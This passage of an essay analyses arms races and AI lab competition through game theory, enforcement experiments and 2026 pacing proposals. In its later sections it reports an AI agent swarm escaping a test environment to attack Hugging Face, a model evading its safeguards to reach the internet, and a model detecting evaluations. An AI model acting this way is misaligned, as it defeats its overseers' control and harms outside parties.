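Research in Britain had a larger effect. In 1939 physicists had thought a bomb would need many tons of natural uranium. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, might be enough. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to investigate, and in July 1941 it reported that ten kilograms would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website atomicarchive.com, credits this report with helping the American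 effort "turn the corner". But the head of the American committee had filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists, and Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had responded.

So awareness did speed up the American project, but learning that a bomb was affordable mattered most. Ord explains that a government that spends too little on a new weapon loses its money and gets nothing, so it hesitates while it doesn't know whether it can afford the weapon. For the same reason, the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb was possible.

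The war also made a great difference, because it provided both an enemy and a willingness to spend. Frisch later said he had reported the idea rather than dropping it because Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. Like Hofstadter's superrational player, Frisch treated his own reasoning as evidence of what his counterparts were thinking, but he concluded that he should race. He seems to have been wrong about the details. The evidence suggests that German scientists never considered the fast-neutron bomb he and Peierls had worked out, and in 1942 their government decided against a full-scale project.

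Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew. If Hitler alone had the bomb, everyone else would lose so much that even a small chance of it could justify racing. Better information about Germany might have lowered the scientists' estimate of that chance to almost nothing, but Britain and the United States did surprisingly little spying on the German programme.

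By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the American bomb project because of that threat, so he left its laboratory at Los Alamos. Hardly anyone followed him. Fear of a German bomb had brought many of the scientists into the project, but the work continued after that fear was gone.

### Game theorists in the arms race

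In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the game later called the prisoner's dilemma. Over the next decade RAND advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy, so some of the people who knew most about such games helped plan an arms race.

Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s, recalls in his memoir that his colleagues there were brilliant and worked at all hours because they believed they were saving the world. They were obsessed with the danger that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. If they were right, the United States urgently needed to build more missiles. But in 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, while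 the United States had about forty.

Bad intelligence caused this mistake, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev contributed by boasting that he was turning out missiles like sausages. Game theory did not cause it, but the analysts' training helped them see what would follow if the estimate was right, which made the estimate more frightening. Rivalry would probably have led to a build-up anyway. The United States deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles after it learned the truth.

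The same way of thinking helped to found the theory of arms control. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as cooperation between enemies who both want to avoid a war. Schelling had already analysed how fear of a surprise attack can feed on itself, because each side may strike first only to avoid being second. This is the same "reverberant doubt" that arises in Hofstadter's button game. If both sides have weapons that can survive an attack, neither needs to rush to strike, so each has a reason to want the other's weapons to be safe from attack. Members of a joint Harvard-MIT seminar took such ideas into government, and some contributed to the superpowers' first agreement to limit nuclear arms, in 1972.

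The theory was sometimes an argument for having fewer weapons, but it also gave both sides a reason to build missile submarines, which are hard to destroy in a first strike.

Bostrom suggests that the leader in an arms race has a reason to slow down even without an agreement, because secrets may leak faster when the gap is wide. If so, a leader that rushes to the next generation of weapons gains little extra lead and brings both sides sooner to a more destructive level. The dates in Ord's report are consistent with this. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb four years after the United States did. The United States tested its first fusion bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that partly used fusion in 1953 and a true fusion bomb in 1955.

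### Laboratories founded out of fear

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a laboratory that aimed to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December. The email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

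The fear of a rival soon arose within OpenAI too. In a 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected to Musk that the structure he wanted would allow him to become a dictator. They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, which he worried DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create.

If Altman is right, people who warned about AI also helped to start these projects. In 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that AI could destroy humanity, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is only Altman's opinion, and he was partly teasing, but he describes an attention hazard.

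Money and ordinary competition would have produced an AI industry anyway. By 2015 several large companies were hiring the leading researchers, and DeepMind already had Google's resources. But OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so fear of Google explains its founding better than the hope of profit does. Commercial incentives became more important later, when OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power.

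Other founders could also use Altman's argument. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each founder could sincerely believe that their own laboratory would be safer, but every new laboratory gave the existing ones another rival to worry about.

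### Who would cause the danger

Whether people who know of a danger race or show restraint depends partly on whether they can act together. Breit had a committee that editors would listen to. Bohr planned to avoid an arms race by bringing the Soviet Union into the atomic project as a partner. He persuaded Roosevelt to consider the plan, but Churchill blocked it. Towards the end of the war, according to the CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck were among the scientists in Chicago who tried to convince policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. They argued for international control using the same knowledge that had started the project.

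Who people think would cause the danger matters even more. In 1939 a possible German bomb threatened Britain and the United States, while an American bomb seemed to threaten neither, so Einstein's letter warning Roosevelt was a reason to build one first. Once both superpowers could destroy each other, each also had to fear that its own new weapons might provoke an attack. This gave Schelling and Halperin's readers a reason for restraint that Roosevelt had lacked.

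In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the atomic bomb's designers, noticed that the heat of an explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would burn up the whole world. Ord quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. New calculations soon convinced the scientists that this could not happen, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped. If Teller had been right, it would not have been enough for them alone to stop, because a German bomb could have caused the same disaster.

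Warnings about AI usually include two kinds of danger, that nobody could control a superintelligent AI and that whoever controlled it would use it to do harm. The first is a reason not to build one, but someone who believes that Google could control it, and fears what Google would do with it, has a reason to start a laboratory.

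## What agreements need besides awareness

Szilard's secrecy pact of 1939 relied on promises. A laboratory that joined could not check whether the others were withholding their papers, and nobody would have punished it for publishing its own. Players who understand a race can see that they would all prefer restraint, but an agreement can also change what each of them gets by racing.

### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

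In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 3/4, a penalty of just over 1/4 is enough to make restraint dominant if every violation is caught, but real inspectors miss some. If they catch half, the expected penalty is halved, so the penalty itself must exceed 1/2. In general, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed 1 − r.

| Chance of getting caught | Penalty needed at r = 3/4 |
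|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.25 |
| 50% | above 0.5 |
| 25% | above 1 |
| 10% | above 2.5 |

A heavy penalty can make up for weak inspections only to a point. With a 10% chance of being caught, a violator would have to lose two and a half times the whole benefit of racing, which is 1 in these units. Few governments could take that much from a large company, let alone from another state.

False alarms raise the penalty needed to deter racing. Suppose inspectors catch half of violators but also accuse one innocent player in ten. Racing then raises the chance of a penalty by only 40 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 0.625.

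Players can also commit themselves to holding back by each leaving a deposit with a third party, who returns it only if that player doesn't race. Both would agree to this at r = 3/4, because each would end up with 0 instead of −1/2. But they need a third party they both trust, and that party needs a way to find out who raced.

In a stag hunt with r = 3/2, inspections are enough without any penalty if they make a player more than 2/3 confident that her rival is holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, how quickly the news reaches her also matters.

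### Promises that bind only if others join

A conditional commitment takes effect once enough others have made the same commitment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, came into force only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered.

In the stag hunt with r = 3/2, a player loses nothing by signing such a commitment. If the rival doesn't sign, the signer is free to race and gets −1/2, as she would have anyway. If the rival does sign, both hold back and get 0, and neither wants to break the agreement because racing alone would yield −1/2. The players don't need to trust each other before they sign, and nobody has to enforce the agreement afterwards.

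Both players would also sign at r = 3/4, since 0 is better than −1/2. But once the agreement takes effect, each can gain 1/4 by breaking it. The condition protects a player from being the only one to promise restraint, but it doesn't deter cheating, so a prisoner's dilemma still needs the penalty.

With more players, some may prefer to stay outside an agreement. In the earlier race between ten companies, each racer does 0.3 of damage to every company. Suppose a pact takes effect when four have joined. The fourth company improves its result from −2 to −1.8 by joining. A fifth would get −1.5 inside the pact and −0.8 outside it, so it stays out and the pact stops at four members. A pact that required all ten would remove the incentive to stay out, because each company would know that refusing meant getting −2 instead of 0. But it would also let any one company block the pact, including a company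 that sees little danger.

### Talk, fines and both together

Game theory predicts that in a prisoner's dilemma, unenforceable promises won't change what people do, and nobody will pay to punish others. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested both predictions in the laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*.

Eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a common pool, which paid less per token the more the group put in. The group would have earned most by putting in 36 tokens altogether. If each player makes the best reply to the others, each puts in 8, which makes 64, and the group gets about 40% of the largest possible gain from the pool. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised what happened when players had 25 tokens each per round:

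| Rules | Share of the largest possible gain | Share after paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | −3% | |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | |
| Fines, no discussion | 39% | no improvement left |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | |
| Groups that declined to | 56% | |

Players who could neither talk nor fine one another did worse than selfish, well-trained players would have done. Teaching them to choose their best replies could have raised their results to about 40% at most, and discussion alone raised them further. After each discussion, players chose in private and learned only the group's total, so they could not identify a cheat. Angry remarks about an unknown "scumbucket" were often enough to make the cheat return to the agreement.

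Players broke their agreements more often when cheating was more tempting. In a version with 10 tokens each, players who talked got nearly all of the possible gain and broke their agreements 5% of the time. With 25 tokens each, a cheater could take much more, and players broke their agreements 13% of the time.

In the experiments with fines, a player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from another. People did this far more often than the theory predicts, mostly to players who had overused the pool. A few seem to have fined cautious players in revenge, guessing that those players had fined them. Without an agreement about what deserved a fine, the costs used up everything the group had gained.

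The groups in the last two rows could decide together whether to have fines at all. Four of the six adopted them, and their members broke the agreement 4% of the time, compared with 42% in the other two. Six groups is a very small sample, and because the groups chose for themselves, the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to accept fines. In a later experiment with Ostrom, participants steered figures around a screen to collect tokens, and communication worked better than penalties, according to the press report *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

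I think this is fairly good evidence for a modest version of the awareness claim. Players used the discussions to work out together which joint plan was best, so shared understanding was part of what helped. But the discussions also let them make promises, scold one another and agree on punishments, which a course on game theory would not.

### When the danger works as a penalty

Countries usually face a prisoner's dilemma when cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that this can change near a known tipping point. He writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country has its own reason to comply if breaking the agreement would push the world past that point.

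In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges before buying chips. In one version, they knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips.

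With a known threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If everyone buys 15 chips, each player spends €6, receives €7.50 from the group's chips and avoids the loss. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95 (the price less her own share of what it pays) and loses €15, so nobody wants to hold back. If nobody else buys anything, she can't reach the threshold of 150 alone and shouldn't buy expensive chips either.

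Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 140 and 160, and the group has bought 160 chips. Buying one chip fewer raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/20, and 1/20 of €15 is €0.75. That is less than the €0.95 a player saves by not buying the chip, so each player holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is 145 to 155, one chip fewer raises the chance by 1/10, an expected loss of €1.50, so she buys the chip. Players hold back once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

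| Threshold | Type of game | Result in ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Stag hunt | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Stag hunt | 4 certainly avoided it, 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Prisoner's dilemma | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Prisoner's dilemma | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

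All the players had answered control questions about the rules and practised for five rounds, so the groups that failed understood the game about as well as the groups that succeeded. The groups that failed lacked one fact about the danger. Outside the dividing line, players also used their pledges differently, mainly to get others to contribute.

This is the clearest evidence I know of that knowledge alone can turn a dilemma into a coordination problem, but the effect depends on what people know. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), cooperation survived uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be but collapsed under uncertainty about where the threshold was. Most warnings about AI describe how bad a loss of control would be, and nobody can say at what level of capability it would happen. Tests that showed how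 close a system was to that level might do more to encourage restraint than another warning.

The size of the loss still matters. If catastrophe had cost each player €150, the dividing line would have been a range of about 158 chips, and all five versions would have been stag hunts. Racers who expect to lose everything can therefore tolerate much uncertainty about the threshold. For other cases, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend deliberate penalties, again citing the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries outside it.

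### Germ weapons, missiles and mirror bacteria

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded a secret weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

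The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme's civilian arm, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991. The lack of inspections hid the Soviet programme from the Americans and, if Alibek's colleagues thought as he did, let Soviet officials believe they were only keeping up. Diplomats later spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest laboratories.

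The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had the inspections that the Convention lacked. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and kept a permanent post at the gates of a missile plant in each country.

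These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made counter-accusations. After five more years of argument the United States withdrew, complaining also that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. American intelligence had found the missile without inspectors, so the problem by then was the lack of a penalty. The strongest response the treaty offered was withdrawal, which also released Russia from its obligations. Even so, the treaty had lasted 31 years and eliminated the weapons it covered.

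Mirror bacteria are a different case. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* that nobody should make one, because immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might all fail to stop it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the group had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, but their own analysis changed their minds.

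Here awareness seems to have worked as the awareness claim says it does. A living mirror cell would bring hardly any benefit beyond the achievement of making it. Mirror molecules can be useful in drugs, but chemists can make those without a living cell. So r, the damage relative to the benefit, is very large even if we give the scientists' worst predictions only a modest probability. That makes restraint the best choice whatever others do. Biological weapons, medium-range missiles and advanced AI offer their owners much more benefit.

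The restraint appears to be holding. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported no known active projects to create mirror organisms, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such work, in some cases as recently as 2019. In February, however, WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) had stated that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. On 28 July, the American administration released a policy that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026), a category that includes creating mirror organisms (U.S. Government, 2026). CITI Program points out that the ban does not cover all privately funded work, and no binding global ban exists.

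But mirror life can't be built yet, so nobody has had to resist building it. Ireland gives expert estimates of another 10 to 30 years, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, urges governments to set up guardrails well before then. The board also expects progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. A single person with unusual aims would then be enough to undo everyone else's restraint. Scientists also disagree about how far short of a living cell research should stop, because the earlier steps lead to useful medicines. A warning may not be enough to stop work that has those benefits.

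### Who pays for enforcement

A sceptic can object that penalties only move the problem of cooperation to enforcement. Somebody has to pay the inspectors, accuse a powerful rival and put up with its revenge, while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom calls making rules a "second-level dilemma" for this reason. The sceptic might conclude that players who could cooperate well enough to enforce an agreement could have cooperated without it.

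One reply is that the second dilemma can be much easier to solve than the first. At r = 3/4, a player whose rival starts racing can race too, which leaves her with −1/2. If she could bring the rival back to restraint instead, it would be worth giving up as much as 1/2 to do so. With only two players, she can't leave the job to anyone else. Ten players might each hope that another will act, but they can also share the burden. And if a threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so the players lose little by making it.

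Participants in Ostrom's experiments paid to fine each other even when theory predicted that they wouldn't, and most groups set up fines when they had the chance. Paying the enforcer also helps, as in Törbel, where villagers let an official keep half of each fine. Companies within one country hardly face the problem of finding an enforcer, since courts and regulators already exist and don't depend on the companies' goodwill.

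The replies are weaker for rival states. In the laboratory, software deducted the fines, so nobody could refuse to pay. The United States had no such power over Russia in 2014. States can instead withhold something the violator needs, as members of the Montreal Protocol do with trade. In AI, the obvious candidate is advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. That threat works until the violator has stockpiled enough chips or learns to make its own.

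### What inspectors could check about AI training

Large training runs are hard to hide. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 29,000 chips 100 days and draw something like 40 megawatts. Satellite images or electricity records could reveal an operation of that size, but not what the chips were computing.

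In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an agreement without exposing trade secrets. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips, but warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined cheat.

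If inspectors can determine what an individual chip has been used for, they can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a company secretly uses 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 60 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in it. If the secret run uses only 0.1% of the chips, the chance falls to 6%, and at r = 3/4 the penalty would have to be more than four times the whole benefit of racing. These figures also assume that the inspectors know about all the chips, since chips in an undeclared building can't be sampled.

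The timing of a penalty also matters. A later fine will not deter a developer that expects a successful run to put it beyond punishment. Inspectors would have to detect the run during the months it takes, and someone would have to be ready to stop it.

Training is also hard to tell apart from ordinary use. In much recent training, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, so most of the computing resembles answering customers. If an agreement allowed companies to keep selling their existing models, they could hide this kind of training within their ordinary business.

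*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An unmonitored cluster of 16 such chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. But the limit assumes today's methods. If researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computing, that cluster could do it in six months. The proposal therefore also bans some research. This ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because they would depend on interviews, informers and spies to learn about new methods.

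## What AI companies did after they agreed on the danger

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. These rivals had now told the public and one another that their technology might kill everyone. If awareness of the danger were enough to end the AI race, the race should have begun to slow around then.

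The race sped up. The signatories may have agreed on less than it seems, since the statement gave no probability or date, and they didn't have to believe that their own next model was dangerous to sign it. Two months earlier, another open letter had called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed that letter, but Altman and Amodei did not, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express.

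In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he didn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time. He compares doing research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of Conitzer's game, he thought r was still low but expected it to become high one day.

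Altman had known the case for caution even longer. In early 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, he published two posts on why people should fear superintelligence and regulate it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023).

### Promises that depend on rivals

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the "if-then commitments" that AI companies began to publish. A company promises that if one of its models turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, it will add certain safeguards or hold the model back. Karnofsky concedes that many of these promises are vague and that the companies label them exploratory, but he thinks that trying something and revising it is the best hope of managing the risks quickly enough.

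A company that keeps such a promise may have to stop alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since made exceptions for that case. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it may relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

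A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis and Amodei had both said they would favour a pause if their rivals paused too. A player in a stag hunt would both say this and change its policy as Anthropic did, because it would rather hold back if the others do but won't promise to hold back alone.

The remarks at Davos were also much weaker than the conditional commitments that brought the Montreal Protocol into force. A chief executive who says he would favour a pause has not promised to start one when the others agree, or said who the others are. If they include every company in China, he may never have to pause.

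### What the July letter made public

By June 2026, Amodei was writing that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable", mainly because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and by September there were 1,386. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

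John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His reason is close to the last premise of the awareness claim, so it matters what the statement made common knowledge.

The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. He considers the wording masterful because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether the time to act had come. He also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

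The same wording limits what anyone can learn from a signature. A company that saw its rival's chief scientist on the list could infer that he wanted the option to slow down, but not that his employer would ever use it.

The letter's signatories also wrote that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These statements gave reason for pessimism, because companies in a stag hunt need confidence in one another and more than a thousand insiders were publicly explaining why their employers would find it hard to go first. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI, commented in the September copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that the plan would work only if it were international, which adds more players whom each company has to trust.

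### Amodei's September essay and the replies

Also in July, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his September essay, Amodei gives this attack as one of two reasons why he now wanted to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps:

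1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements in which rivals hold back their products. The companies can't remove this legal obstacle themselves, however well they understand one another.

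Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied favourably within about a day. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and made the only commitment of the three, promising that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan.

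In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage of it. But in a true prisoner's dilemma, each would race even with that assurance. If assurance is all they lack, they are in a stag hunt, and the prospects for an agreement are better than Martin's label implies.

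Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories were roughly like Ostrom's players who could talk but not fine one another, except that those players could meet again before every round.

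In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an AI safety nonprofit, assess it, as Reuters reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. METR published its findings in November, including that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Rivals learned something that Anthropic could otherwise have hidden, but this may not make them more careful. In the race models, knowing how capable a rival is can lead companies to take more risks, whereas being able to see that a rival has stopped usually helps. Evaluators could therefore do more good by confirming that a company has slowed down. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

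### Two proposals on one day

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models and could block a release or a training run. A company would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that the proposed wait is about 60 to 90 days and that the responsible agency could extend it.

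A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and to raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. They complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is the problem a player faces in a stag hunt.

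Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI has started to publish its own figures, although competitors could learn from them. Diario TI, in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, points out that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, that outsiders can't check OpenAI's numbers, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much better at reasoning. Altman and Brockman also leave open where the first threshold should be, who would verify it, and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

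The leaders of two rival companies had now publicly asked for limits on the same day, but they wanted different limits. Amodei wants the law to set them, while OpenAI proposes standards that the laboratories would share. Torges described the general problem that players who all want an agreement may still disagree about which one. Agreement is still possible here because the proposals overlap. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure.

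### What the companies gave up and what they resumed

Gao was wrong that nobody would stop alone, at least for short stops. OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the second half of 2026:

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What it continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra | Just over two weeks | Released Astra in September |
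| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | While it did safety and security work | Released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier that month |
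| Anthropic, November | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Safety research with the new model |

OpenAI's two pauses followed problems with its own models. Rodriguez reports that the first came after OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the second came after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. A company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix them. In the simple game, this harm is the part of r that a racer does to itself. The pauses show that OpenAI responds to evidence of danger, but not that it will give anything up for a joint slowdown.

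OpenAI also accepted a good deal of uncertainty when it resumed. It released Astra even though, according to Rodriguez, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers had told OpenAI that they could not establish whether it was safe.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Lotz quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, the delay is nearly half of that gap.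 UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) that Anthropic's smaller research projects will make up for part of the lost time, so the actual setback is smaller.

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mostly from teams that had been making its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. While they work on safety, they can't make the next model more capable, so the reassignment may set Anthropic back as much as the delay.

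The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, and Reuters notes that it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. If a new generation of models takes four months to build and nobody could do anything useful during the wait, 14 days would slow progress by about 10%, and 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33% to 43%. These are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as a first step that Anthropic may extend.

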